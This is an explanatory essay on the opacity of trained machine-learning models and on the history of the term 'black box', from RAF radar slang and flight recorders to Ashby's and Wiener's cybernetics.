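# Why Large Machine-Learning Models Are Called Black Boxes, and Where the Term Comes From

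## Written programs, trained models and the meanings of "opaque"

A black box is a system that an observer knows only through its inputs and outputs. The term comes from the aircraft electronics of the Second World War. Today people mostly apply it to machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted automatically to fit data. These models read medical scans, score loan applications and write computer code, and their builders often cannot say why a model gave a particular answer.

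Nothing hides the inside of the model from its builders. A neural network, the most common kind of large model, is fully transparent in a strictly mathematical sense, as the philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) notes in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. Its owner can print every number in it, even if there are billions, and redo every step of the calculation. But the owner generally cannot translate that calculation into statements about scans or loans that would show how the parts work together to produce an output. When people call such a model opaque, they mean that a given person cannot follow its workings, even with all of them on the screen.

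### Writing a program and training a network

A programmer who writes software by hand breaks a task into steps and writes each step in a programming language. If a delivery app lets customers tip the driver, somebody decided that it should and wrote the code that shows the button and charges the card. The programmer also named the quantities involved, and later readers can use those names to find their way around the code.

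A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result on. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay the same once training is over. The results that the units compute for a given input are the network's activations, and they change with each input.

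Developers do make choices here. They pick the layout of the network, the learning procedure and the data, but Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that they do not typically choose the values the parameters end up with. Those values come out of a loop:

1. Collect examples, each one an input paired with the output the developers want.
2. Set the parameters to arbitrary starting values and run the network on the examples.
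3. Measure how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, and boil that down to a single number, the error.
4. Work backwards from the error through the network to find, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the error.
5. Move every parameter a little in the helpful direction, run the examples again, and repeat until the error stops falling.

In this loop, the developers supply examples of the task done correctly and a way to measure errors, but nobody writes down a method for doing the task.

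### One small rule in two forms

The rule "output 1 if a and b differ", where a and b are each 0 or 1, can be written in one line of Python code, `1 if a != b else 0`. Someone with a week of programming experience can read it.

A small network can do the same job. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, use one from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville:

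```
h1 = max(0, a + b)
h2 = max(0, a + b - 1)
output = h1 - 2*h2
```

The expression max(0, z) keeps z if it is positive and replaces it with 0 otherwise. Only four inputs are possible, so checking them all is easy.

| a | b | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|----|----|--------|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network needs the two units in the middle because a single weighted sum cannot express the rule. As b rises, the output has to rise when a is 0 and fall when a is 1, but a weighted sum gives b the same weight whatever a is. The middle units solve this by mapping (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same pair of activations, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. A weighted sum of h1 and h2 is then enough.

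The network's nine parameters are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0. Someone given this list and told where each number goes could run the network, but wouldn't find the word "differ" anywhere in the list. Changing the −2 to −1 produces a network for another rule, "output 1 if at least one of a and b is 1", yet neither number resembles the rule it helps compute. Different numbers can also implement the original rule. A network with h1 = max(0, a − b), h2 = max(0, b − a) and output = h1 + h2 gives the same four answers as the original network.

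The textbook network adds a and b rather than comparing them. It outputs 1 when the sum is 1 and 0 when the sum is 0 or 2, which on the four permitted inputs gives the same result as checking whether a and b differ. But if both inputs are 0.5, the network outputs 1 even though they are equal, while the line of Python outputs 0. The description "this network checks whether two inputs differ" therefore reflects what its designers wanted and which inputs they had in mind, and a reader cannot recover it from the parameters alone.

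The textbook uses parameters picked by hand for teaching. Training could have found them using only arithmetic on the output errors. Suppose every parameter is correct except the last weight, v, which is −1 when it should be −2. Only the input (1, 1) gives a wrong output, 2 + v, which is 1 instead of 0. Cinar and Gaussier measure error as the average squared miss over the four inputs, here (2 + v)²/4, or 0.25. The slope of that error with respect to v is (2 + v)/2, or 0.5, so lowering v will reduce the error. If each step subtracts half the slope from v, the first step moves v to −1.25 and reduces the error to about 0.14. The second moves v to about −1.44 and reduces the error to about 0.08. After twenty steps, v is within a hundredth of −2. Real training adjusts all the parameters at once, and there is no reason to expect it to settle on such round numbers.

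A person with a pencil can work out what nine parameters do in a few minutes, but current models are far larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, and reading them at one per second without a break would take nearly 89,000 years. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the Beijing company put all of them online for anyone to download on 27 July 2026. The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model* described Kimi K3 as the largest open model released up to then.

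Even then, the reader might have gained the wrong kind of knowledge. Zednik notes that many networks represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not correspond neatly to individual parameters. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026) summarise in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*: how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries out that algorithm, and what happened on a particular run, down to the hardware and the input data. For the small network, a row of the table records a run, and "output 1 if a and b differ" describes the algorithm. Somebody with enough computers can run Kimi K3 as often as they like and record every activation, and still have no description of its algorithm.

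### Opaque to whom?

Most philosophers start from a definition of opacity as a relation between a system and a person, not a property of the system alone. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in science, defined a system as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain an output.

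Zednik illustrates the point with a bank's loan-scoring model, an example he takes from Tomsett and colleagues. A teller who types in an applicant's details needs to know what to enter in each field and which output is the risk score. The engineer who maintains the model needs to know about the quantities computed between input and output. A regulator wants to know whether the model complies with anti-discrimination law, and the applicant is subject to a decision that someone else makes with the model's help. A printout of the parameters might help the engineer but not the applicant. The same model can therefore be a black box to one of these people and not to another.

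Why does a given person lack the knowledge? The sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three answers in 2016, and writers on the subject have used them ever since. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets them out as follows:

- **Secrecy.** A company or a state keeps the workings to itself, for protection or in order to deceive.
- **Lack of technical training.** Reading and writing code is a specialist skill, and most people do not have it.
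- **Mismatch.** The model results from mathematical optimisation over a very large number of quantities at once, and human beings do not reason on that scale or in that style.

*Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on AI in medicine, calls the last of these "cognitive mismatch" and describes it as the case where humans cannot understand any explanation of the model's reasoning. Burrell's own wording, which the same work quotes, is weaker. It refers only to a mismatch between the mathematics and the demands of human reasoning, which people might be able to overcome with effort.

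The nine-parameter network shows that the sources of opacity can occur separately. If its owner hides the parameters, it is opaque through secrecy, although an outsider who is allowed to try all four inputs can learn its output for each. It is opaque through lack of training to somebody who doesn't know the notation max(0, z), but a two-minute lesson would fix that. It has hardly any opacity from mismatch, because a person can keep nine numbers in mind. Other systems combine the sources differently. A court's risk score may be simple arithmetic that its vendor will not disclose, while Kimi K3 is public but far too large for a person to keep in mind.

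According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell separated the sources of opacity because people have to recognise which form they face before they can match it to a measure that prevents harm. Forcing a company to publish its parameters addresses secrecy but does not help a reader who cannot interpret them. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* takes a fairly hopeful view of lack of training and mismatch, and proposes to address both by building systems that explain themselves. This works only if the explanation describes what the system actually did, and an explanation can be plausible without doing so.

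Burrell's categories do not neatly fit a fully trained expert who faces too many connections to check. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) objects that "illiteracy", Burrell's word for the lack of training, poorly describes this problem. It prefers the term opacity "in practice", meaning that the expert could understand the machine in principle but will never have the time. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) likewise stresses that machine learning is opaque to experts and programmers as well as users. Doboszewski and Elder go further, writing that opacity from complexity affects all users equally.

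That is compatible with Humphreys' definition, though it may sound like a return to treating opacity as a property of the machine. If nobody alive can follow a model, it is opaque to each of them now, but it might not be opaque to a researcher with better tools next year.

### The claim that trained models are different

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that modern generative AI is opaque "in a way that fundamentally differs from traditional software". Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which builds large models and also studies how they work internally. He argued that a video-game character speaks a line because a person programmed it in, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chose one word over another. He repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are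 built". Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, drew the same contrast in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and security, saying that in ordinary software an engineer wrote every line.

The claim sounds like a single statement, but it bundles together three questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

A model's opacity could come from restricted access, from its size, or from how it was made. If access is the obstacle, an auditor who receives the parameters should understand the model much better than one who can only send inputs and read outputs. If size is the obstacle, patient study should make small trained networks understandable, but not very large hand-written programs. Amodei's description of models as grown suggests that the obstacle is how they are made. But trained parameters can be easy to interpret. Duede mentions linear regression, the standard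 method for fitting a straight-line relationship to data. A procedure sets its parameters automatically too, yet in a regression that predicts house prices, the parameter for floor area is the predicted price of one more square metre. Explaining opacity by how a model was made may also combine two problems, since *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the opacity of what a model has learned from the opacity of the process by which it learned.

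Humphreys had a stronger term, "essential" opacity, for systems whose relevant elements a person cannot come to know. Zednik explains that even this is a practical limit, set by time, money and computing power, so better techniques can reduce it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* holds that machine learning will often bring opacity "in principle" as well, because such systems determine part of their own programming, not necessarily under human oversight. This inference is shaky, since nobody oversaw the making of the heart and physiologists still worked out how it pumps. Amodei does not think the opacity is permanent and would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers will have a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. His company sells such models and hopes to gain commercially from interpretability,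 so his forecast needs support from results.

*Deep opacity and AI* treats the standard kind of opacity as specific to machine learning, but the history of the concept gives some reason to doubt this. Humphreys introduced epistemic opacity in 2004 to describe computer simulations, whose equations and code scientists write themselves. He called them opaque because most steps in the computation are not open to direct inspection and verification. Doboszewski and Elder quote the philosopher Eric Winsberg as saying that the people who build and use climate models do not always fully understand which features account for a model's successes and failures.

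## Wartime radar and navigation sets and the origin of the term

The term "black box" predates both machine learning and the computer simulations that Humphreys called opaque. The usual account traces it to British airmen of the Second World War, who used it for the new radio, radar and navigation sets in their aircraft. Much of this equipment was secret, and it came in black housings with a non-reflective finish. After the war the name passed to flight recorders, and engineers gave it the input-output sense it has today.

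This account makes three claims that need separate evidence: that the boxes were black, that "black box" was Royal Air Force (RAF) slang, and that the war produced the phrase. There is good evidence for the slang but little for the black finish. The phrase predates the war, since American writers were describing electronic equipment as black boxes in print several years earlier.

### What the sets did for a crew

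British bombers flew mostly at night, and early in the war most could not find their targets. By an official estimate, only 10% of night sorties reached the target area until the spring of 1942. The navigator in a Lancaster bomber sat behind the pilot in a curtained-off space where he could use a light, according to the caption of Anzac Portal's photograph *IWM CH12288*. Early in the war, navigators plotted the course from their instruments and what the crew could see of the ground.

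Gee, which entered service in the spring of 1942, let an aircraft's crew work out their position. Stations in England sent out synchronised radio pulses, and a set in the aircraft displayed the difference between their arrival times. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so if stations A and B send a pulse at the same instant and the pulse from A arrives 100 microseconds earlier, the aircraft is 30 kilometres nearer to A than to B. The places that meet this condition form a curve on a map. The time difference from a third station gives another curve, and the aircraft is where the curves cross.

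The navigator could do all this without knowing how the set measured time. With Gee in use, the share of night sorties that reached the target area rose to 80%. But Gee's range was only about 350 kilometres at the heights bombers usually flew, because the pulses could not follow the curve of the Earth. That covered the Ruhr but not central Germany. The Germans could also jam the signals.

H2S had no such limit on range, because the transmitter travelled with the aircraft. A rotating aerial in the bomber's belly sent radio waves about nine centimetres long towards the ground and picked up the echoes. Buildings, with their vertical sides, return much stronger echoes than fields or water. The set plotted each echo on a screen by its direction and delay, producing a rough map of coastlines, rivers and towns. Crews used Gee or some other method to get within about 50 miles of the target, then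 switched on the radar and bombed through cloud. A newspaper printed Winston Churchill's description of the device, from his war memoirs, under the heading *"The Hinge of Fate" Use of Radar in Aerial Bombing*.

H2S radar was first used on an operation at the end of January 1943, when thirteen bombers carrying it set out for Hamburg. Six of them reached the city with the set still working. From October 1943 to March 1944, 93% of the British strategic bombing effort depended on H2S.

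### Dated uses of the phrase

*black box* (2020), an article on the website Wordorigins, collects early examples of the term from newspapers and journals, four of them from before 1945. It lists the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s entry of September 2011 among its sources.

| Date | Publication | What the writer described as a black box |
|---|---|---|
| May 1932 | *Astronautics* | A radio keyboard on a destroyer, for steering the crewless target ship USS Utah |
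| November 1936 | *Marshfield News-Herald*, Wisconsin | A dark room on wheels, for scoring practice bombing runs |
| January 1937 | *Daily Clarion Ledger*, Mississippi | A police radio transmitter |
| July 1943 | *The Asheville Citizen*, North Carolina | An automatic gunsight on the B-17 bomber |

The examples from 1932 and 1937 show that "black box" was used for electronic equipment before the war, although neither device was British or carried on aircraft.

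It is less clear that these examples show the term already existed. The writer in *Astronautics* mentions a little black box with keys like a typewriter's, and the reporter in Mississippi saw a big one with a couple of dials and a few switches. Both were presumably describing the colour of the cabinet. Someone who uses "black box" as a name means a kind of device, whatever its colour, and expects listeners to know which kind. The 1943 description of a gunsight is closer to that use. The reporter describes a small black box "packed with intricate machinery" that aims the guns, while the gunner only has to twist a dial and press a trigger, but the words still describe an object that was small and black.

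The dark room of 1936 was a camera obscura with no electronics. A lens in the roof projected an image of the passing bomber onto a sheet of paper so that a scorer could trace its path. Airmen may have called such rooms black boxes as early as 1916. In *What is a Black Box?*, a thread on a First World War forum, a user describes a grandfather's diary from the Royal Flying Corps in Egypt that year. The diary mentions a large "Black Box", apparently with a lens, that took up two-thirds of a building, and another user suggests that it was a camera obscura. This is one person's reading of a family diary, and nothing connects it with the radar sets of the 1940s.

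In *A Dictionary of R.A.F. Slang*, the lexicographer Eric Partridge defined "black box or gen box" as an "instrument that enables bomb-aimer to see through clouds or in the dark". The translation company EVS Translations quotes this entry in *Black Box* (2019). The dictionary came out during the war, since The Spectator reviewed it in *Talk Among the Flying* on 23 February 1945.

The other name in the entry makes it possible to identify the instrument. "Gen" was RAF slang for information. *Secret Bombing Device* (1944), a report from London dated 28 November 1944 and printed in New Zealand's Southland Times, describes a radar device that the RAF called the "Gen Box". A bomb-aimer could use it to "see through miles of cloud or darkness". British scientists had done most of the work on it, and it went first into British heavy bombers. The correspondent could not give full details for security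 reasons, but the description fits H2S. It doesn't fit Gee, which gave a navigator his position but no picture of the ground.

In the earliest firm record, the slang refers to one kind of radar, while in the usual account it refers to secret electronics in general. Partridge's wording is close to the newspaper's. He may have seen the same publicity, or both may derive from a phrase used in the RAF.

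Other sources add little evidence. The glossary on the website Aircrew Remembered defines "black box" in almost exactly Partridge's words and, like him, links it to "gen box". It probably copies him, so it should not count as independent evidence. The Evening Post's January 1944 report *Germans Amazed* describes a secret RAF device for bombing in any weather but gives it no nickname.

Partridge's dictionary predates "Radar for Airlines", the article in the British magazine *Flight* that is commonly claimed to be the earliest identified reference to "black boxes". The article is usually dated May 1946. It is sometimes dated 2 May 1945, which is still later than the dictionary, but the magazine's digital archive files the page under 1946. That year also suits the article's subject, the use of the RAF's wartime radar and navigation aids in civil aircraft. If 1946 is right, *Radar* (Shunaman,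 1945), an article in the October issue of the American magazine *Radio-Craft*, is earlier too. It mentions wartime stories about "Mickey" or the "black box". "Mickey" was an American nickname for bombing radar.

The article in *Flight* discusses where to stow the "black boxes" (its inverted commas) on an airliner, and uses the term for radio and radar sets in general. Between early 1945 and the spring of 1946, the term's meaning in print widened from one instrument to a whole class of equipment. The meaning may have widened earlier in speech. A slang dictionary gives only the latest date by which a term existed, because airmen had to use it before Partridge could collect it. If the name began with H2S, it can hardly be older than 1942, when the set first flew.

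People had therefore already described pieces of electronics as "black boxes" before the war, but the description probably became a name during it.

### Were the boxes black?

At least some of the wartime boxes were black. The Australian War Memorial's *Striking by Night*, a museum text about the bomb-aimer's job, describes a black box the size of a suitcase on his left. It was part of the Mark 14 bombsight, an early computer that took in the aircraft's height, speed and course, the wind and the type of bomb, and passed its results to the sight. The description was written later and covers only this device, which was not a radar. EVS Translations and *black box* both state generally that the housings of such devices were black, but neither identifies a particular radar set.

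There is even less evidence for the "non-reflective" finish. The detail rests on secondary sources that don't cite a wartime manual or a surviving set. Someone might have chosen a dull black surface to help aircrews read a faint screen and avoid stray light at night, but that is a guess and doesn't show that anyone did.

The name may not come from the colour. Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder* says "black box" was the wartime term for any equipment that was highly secret and subject to censorship. Another source, *black box*, combines the two explanations, saying the devices were black in colour and also black in the sense that their users did not know how they worked. Partridge's definition doesn't favour either explanation, because it mentions only what the instrument did.

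### The trunk that went to America

A better-documented black container from the war is the tin trunk that a British scientific mission led by Sir Henry Tizard took to the United States in the autumn of 1940. It held a cavity magnetron, a device that generates the powerful, very short radio waves on which H2S later depended. The British had hesitated to show the magnetron to the Americans because they feared German intelligence would get hold of it. They demonstrated it at Bell Laboratories on 6 October, and the disclosure led to the founding of the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose staff built magnetrons into more than 100 radar systems.

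The historian of technology Brittain (1985) tells this story in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* and at one point refers to the mission's "black box", in quotation marks. Borbach's German-language work *Delay* also describes the magnetron travelling in an inconspicuous black box.

The trunk is only a possible influence on the term. It was black and secret, and it carried the part that made the bomb-aimer's radar possible. But Brittain was writing 45 years later, when the phrase was well known, and he first calls the object a trunk. To prove the connection, a historian would need a document from the 1940s in which somebody calls it the black box, or in which an airman links the name of his radar to it. The bomber crews who used the slang had little reason to know about a secret mission of scientists. Some of the people who designed their equipment would have known, and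 might have passed on a joke about black boxes.

### How orange flight recorders got the name

For most people a black box is the flight recorder that investigators look for after an air crash. It stores readings from the aircraft's instruments and the sounds of the cockpit. Its casing must be bright orange or yellow so that searchers can find it in the wreckage. People have pointed out the contradiction since at least December 1967, when a writer in *Flight* noted that the "so-called 'black boxes'" were fluorescent flame-orange.

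Most explanations of the name involve David Warren, a scientist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne. In 1953 he thought of a device that would record the crew's voices as well as the instrument readings, and by 1956 he had a prototype. Aviation authorities mostly took no interest. In 1958 the secretary of the British Air Registration Board, Sir Robert Hardingham, came across the prototype on a visit to the laboratories and arranged for Warren to show it in Britain.

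EVS Translations credits the name to Mr E. Newton of the Accident Investigation Branch, who supposedly called the prototype a "black box" when Warren spoke at Berkeley Square House in London in August 1958. Aviation Week considers the origin uncertain, but gives an account in which a journalist told Warren after a meeting, "This is a wonderful black box." Museums Victoria also places the naming in London but credits no individual, and derives the name from the wartime word for secret equipment.

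These stories are partly compatible. Either Newton or the journalist may have given Warren's recorder the name, and either would have taken it from wartime slang. There may also have been no single moment of naming, since experts were already using "black box" colloquially in 1958, when the British Aeronautical Research Council considered proposals for flight recorders.

Aviation Week also reports a popular explanation unrelated to the war, that early recorders had to be completely dark inside, like a darkroom. François Hussenot and Paul Beaudouin built such a recorder in France in 1939, using a small mirror to move a thin ray of light across eight metres of photographic film. French test centres were still using the design in the 1970s, but it never flew on routine civil flights. Warren's device recorded on magnetic wire, which doesn't need darkness, so the explanation doesn't fit the machine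 he took to London.

In 1942 the Finnish engineer Veijo Hietala built a recorder for test flights of fighter aircraft. The black mechanical box was named "Mata-Hari", after the spy, and the museums of Tampere list it as "Mata-Hari or black box". If Finns called it a black box in 1942, they were using the term for a flight recorder sixteen years before Warren's visit to London. But the museums' label could be more recent, and there is no sign that the British knew about the device.

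The name appeared in American newspapers soon after Warren's visit. On 16 December 1960 a United Air Lines DC-8 collided with another airliner over Staten Island, killing 134 people. The following month two reporters for the New York *Daily News* wrote that "the little black box" had helped to explain the crash. Investigators had learned from it that the jet was flying almost 300 miles an hour too fast, and 3,700 feet higher than its pilot thought. The reporters explained in their next sentence that the box was a flight recorder, so they did not yet expect every reader to know the term.

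A flight recorder is a poor example of a black box in the machine-learning sense, because it is meant to be opened and read by investigators to help explain what happened. *black box* concludes that the recorder owes its name to the older habit of calling any electronic device in a housing a black box, whatever its colour. EVS Translations mentions speculation that the name came instead from the engineers' sense of the term. The example it quotes is from 1949, four years after Partridge's dictionary, which is too late to explain the RAF's slang but doesn't rule out some influence on the people who named the recorder in 1958.

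### Who could understand a wartime set

Bomber crews knew H2S by its controls and its screen. They could learn that a bright patch meant a town and a dark one meant water, and use this to navigate across Germany, but they could not have explained how the set made the picture. In Burrell's terms, the set was opaque to them because of secrecy and lack of training, not because of anything in the machine itself. A bomb-aimer with clearance and a course in electronics could have learned how the set worked.

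The H2S designers, led by Bernard Lovell at the Telecommunications Research Establishment, had the circuit diagrams and knew what each part was for, which helped them find faults. The sets kept breaking down during trials in the autumn of 1942, and the designers traced the trouble mainly to one transformer, which they eventually improved. When crews complained that the picture of the ground close to the aircraft was full of gaps, the team could explain that the aerial was spreading its energy badly at steep angles, and they altered it.

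As late as September 1942 more people doubted H2S than believed in it, and the team had to run statistical experiments with some of the doubters taking part. They wanted to show that the spots on the screen matched real places, and that an observer who homed in on the most prominent spot would arrive at something worth bombing. The team could learn from the circuit diagrams how an echo became a spot of light, but they had to fly over the landscape to find out which parts of it sent back the strongest echoes.

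British officials worried that German engineers would understand the equipment just as well if they got hold of it. They worried most about the magnetron, because it was a solid block of copper and very hard to destroy. In one test an explosive charge blew a ten-foot hole in the side of a Junkers 88, but an expert could still reconstruct the magnetron's dimensions from the fragments. In September 1942 Churchill nevertheless allowed Bomber Command to use the magnetron.

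The Germans recovered an almost complete H2S set from a bomber on the set's second operation, in early February 1943, and another a week later. They worked out what it was for and how it operated, partly from what they learned from surviving crew members. They then assembled a set from parts and saw Berlin on its screen.

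## The sealed bomb-sight: how engineers defined a black box

German engineers learned how H2S worked by taking captured sets apart. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was interested in people who could not take a device apart. In one of his examples, a secret bomb-sight in a sealed case had become defective, and somebody had to decide, without opening the case, whether to return it for repair or scrap it.

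*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), a book on the study of control and communication in animals and machines, has a chapter on what Ashby calls the Problem of the Black Box. An engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals. He may apply any voltages, shocks or other disturbances he likes to the inputs and observe what he can at the outputs. From this he has to deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby mentions the bomb-sight in one sentence and doesn't name the model.

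Ashby's chapter uses "black box" for anything that an observer has to study from outside, whatever its colour and whether or not it is secret, while in RAF slang the term meant a kind of equipment. A telephone engineer faces this problem when he tests equipment surrounded by working machinery that he should not dismantle without good reason. So does a doctor who tests the speech of a patient with brain damage, and so does a child who learns to work a door handle without seeing the mechanism behind it.

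### Keeping a protocol

Ashby asks his readers to imagine a box that has just fallen from a flying saucer, so the experimenter knows nothing about it. The experimenter must first choose what to count as inputs and outputs, because any real object has an indefinite number of both. The experimenter could, for example, prod the box, shine a light on it or take its temperature. Ashby pictures the chosen inputs as levers and the chosen outputs as dials. The experimenter moves the levers and writes down the positions of both levers and dials at each moment, in a record Ashby calls the protocol.

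At this stage the experimenter has no facts about the box, so throwing dice to decide how to move the levers is as good a method as any other.

Ashby's small example has two inputs, α and β, and an output with four possible states, f, g, h and j. The protocol covers 17 moments, which run from left to right:

```

Input:   α  α  α  α  α  β  β  β  α  α  β  α  β  β  α  β  α
Output:  g  j  f  f  f  f  h  h  h  j  f  h  j  f  h  j  f
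```

To find regularities, the experimenter sorts the record by what happened next. At the first moment the input was α and the output g, and at the second the output was j. So under α, g went to j. The 17 moments contain 16 such steps, which fill a table:

| Input | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f, f, f | j | j, j, j | f, f |
| β | h, h, h | no observation | h, h | f, f |

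All the letters within each cell agree, so the box has behaved like a machine with a fixed rule, in which the input and the present output together determine the next output. The experimenter can use the table to predict that if the output is f and he holds the input at β, the output should go to h and stay there. If he then switches the input to α, the output should go to j, then to f, and stay at f.

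If a cell had contained different letters, Ashby would have offered the experimenter two options. The experimenter could look for a variable he had left out, as a chemist might find that a reaction becomes predictable once he accounts for traces of chloride. Or he could stop trying to predict each step and look for regular averages over long stretches of the record.

One cell is empty because the output was g only once, at the first moment, when the input happened to be α, so the experimenter never saw what β does to g. Testing for longer won't help, because from f, h and j, both inputs lead only to f, h or j. Ashby calls a state that can't be brought back, like g, inaccessible. He gives the example of a new type of enemy mine that explodes while somebody is investigating it. A psychologist whose rat has already learned the maze can start again with another rat, but an experimenter can't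 do this with a unique box.

If the box follows a fixed rule, the empty cell could hold any of the four letters, so four different machines would have produced this protocol. Ashby later reprints the table with an f in that cell, though nothing in the protocol supports it. He may have wanted a complete table for his next point, which holds whatever the cell contains.

The stray f breaks Ashby's own rule. He holds that an experimenter can get all obtainable knowledge of a black box by re-coding the protocol, "all that, and nothing more". Re-coding means rearranging the protocol's entries, as the table does with the 16 steps. Ashby calls anything else the experimenter believes about the box "borrowed" knowledge, and the record takes precedence if the two conflict.

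A tester could discover which settings gave wrong results by working the bomb-sight's controls. To guess whether the fault was cheap to repair, the tester also had to know how such sights were built and which parts tended to fail. Ashby accepts that people who have met boxes of the same class can explore a new one more efficiently, so the flying saucer is a purer example of a black box than the bomb-sight.

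### Many circuits with one behaviour

In the 1920s, telephone companies needed filters, circuits that pass some frequencies and block others. Engineers typically took a particular circuit and worked out how it behaved. In his 1926 doctoral thesis, thirty years before Ashby's book, the German mathematician Wilhelm Cauer started from the behaviour and asked how to find circuits that would produce it.

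*Life and Work of Wilhelm Cauer* (Cauer, Mathis and Pauli, 2000), co-written by Cauer's son Emil, describes his work on circuits made of resistors, coils and capacitors. The behaviour in question was the impedance, the ratio of voltage to current at the terminals for each frequency. In later papers Cauer showed that an engineer can mathematically transform the currents inside such a circuit and arrive at a different circuit with exactly the same impedance. One of the three questions he set for circuit theory was therefore which circuits are equivalent, meaning that they have the same frequency characteristics.

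For example, suppose one sealed box contains a single 6-ohm resistor and another contains two 12-ohm resistors connected in parallel, so that current flows through both. Current is voltage divided by resistance, so at 12 volts the single resistor carries 2 amperes. The 12-ohm resistors carry 1 ampere each, which also makes 2 in total. The total currents are equal at every other voltage V too, because V/12 + V/12 = V/6. The boxes therefore cannot be distinguished by measuring voltage and current at their terminals.

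A 10-ohm and a 15-ohm resistor side by side also behave like a single 6-ohm resistor, and so do a 7-ohm and a 42-ohm resistor. Infinitely many pairs do, because any resistance r above 6 ohms gives the same result when paired with 6r/(r − 6) ohms.

The difference matters if a part fails. If the single resistor burns out, the current stops, but if one of the two 12-ohm resistors burns out, half the current still flows. Someone deciding whether to repair a box would want to know which kind it is, but tests on the working box will not show this.

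An experimenter could also tell the boxes apart by feeling for warm spots. At 12 volts the single resistor gives off 24 watts of heat in one place, while the pair gives off 12 watts in each of two places. But this adds temperature to the outputs, so Ashby would count the result as a new box. Similarly, he notes that a radio set has one diagram of connections for an electrician and another for a mechanic, because an insulator, for example, joins two parts mechanically but keeps them apart electrically.

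Two boxes can behave identically but contain different kinds of machinery. Ashby describes a heavy wheel that turns in a trough of liquid, driven through a spring by a shaft. The input is the position of the shaft and the output is the position of the wheel. He compares it with an electrical circuit containing a coil, a resistor and a capacitor, whose input is a voltage and whose output is the total current that has passed. If an engineer matches the electrical values to the stiffness of the spring, the weight of the wheel and the drag of the liquid, the same sequence of inputs produces the same sequence of outputs in both. If the middle of each machine were covered, nobody could tell them apart, however many tests they ran.

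Wilhelm Cauer had the idea that a circuit's external behavior does not determine its internal design, but later writers introduced the phrase "black box" in accounts of his thesis. Emil Cauer and his co-authors put the phrase in quotation marks when they restate his problem. In the passage they quote from Wilhelm Cauer, he writes about circuits and frequency characteristics.

### How the phrase reached cybernetics

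By 1949 engineers in the Bell telephone system were using the phrase in Ashby's sense. Ryder and Kircher's *Some Circuit Aspects of the Transistor*, published in the Bell System Technical Journal that July, explains how to design circuits around the newly invented transistor without knowing its physics. They wrote that any "black box" with the same electrical behaviour at its terminals would act the same way.

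Ryder and Kircher chose to treat the transistor as a black box, even though they considered its operation reasonably well understood. To calculate its performance from the physics, an engineer needed many numbers that were hard to obtain, whereas measurements at the terminals gave him what he needed directly. An engineer who wanted to understand the physics could read William Shockley's paper on it in the same issue.

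Ashby seems to have taken up the problem two years later. According to the index to his journal on ashby.info, on 20 January 1951 he met the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* (1948) had named the new field. Ashby first considered the theory of the black box on the next page of the journal, so the conversation probably prompted the entry.

Wiener also knew Cauer, whom he met in Göttingen in 1927 and again at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1930–31. Around that time, Wiener and a student drew on Cauer's ideas, among others, in their work on filters. This is a plausible route from circuit theory to cybernetics, though Wiener can't have thought of Cauer as a major influence, since he mentions him only briefly in his autobiography and gets his first name wrong.

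Wiener also came to the same idea through his wartime work on a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) describes how Wiener came to see the predictor as a model of the enemy's mind, then of the Allied gunner, and then of a wide range of human bodily systems. Eventually the predictor, with its associated notions of feedback and black boxes, became his model for understanding the universe.

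In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener defined a black box as an apparatus that performs a definite operation on its present and past input, but whose structure we may know nothing about. A white box is a similar apparatus that somebody has built to a definite structural plan, to produce a relation between input and output chosen in advance. He admitted that the usage of both terms was "not very well determined".

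Wiener wanted white boxes so that he could imitate black ones. His method has four steps:

1. Build a set of white boxes, each of which performs one known operation.
2. Feed the same random electrical noise into the black box and into all the white boxes.
3. For each white box, multiply its output by the output of the black box, moment by moment, and take the average over time.
4. Use each average as the strength of that white box, and add up the outputs of all the white boxes at those strengths.

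This works because Wiener chose the operations so that, with noise as the input, the product of two different white boxes' outputs averages 0, while the square of any one white box's output averages 1. Suppose the black box behaves like three times white box A plus half of white box B. Multiplying its output by A's then gives an average of 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, which is 3. Multiplying it by B's gives an average of 0.5, so the experimenter recovers both strengths without opening the black box.

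Wiener added that, with suitable feedback, the white boxes could adjust their own strengths until together they did the same job as the black box, "even though its internal structure may be vastly different". This working copy shows how the job could be done, but it is not evidence of how the black box does it.

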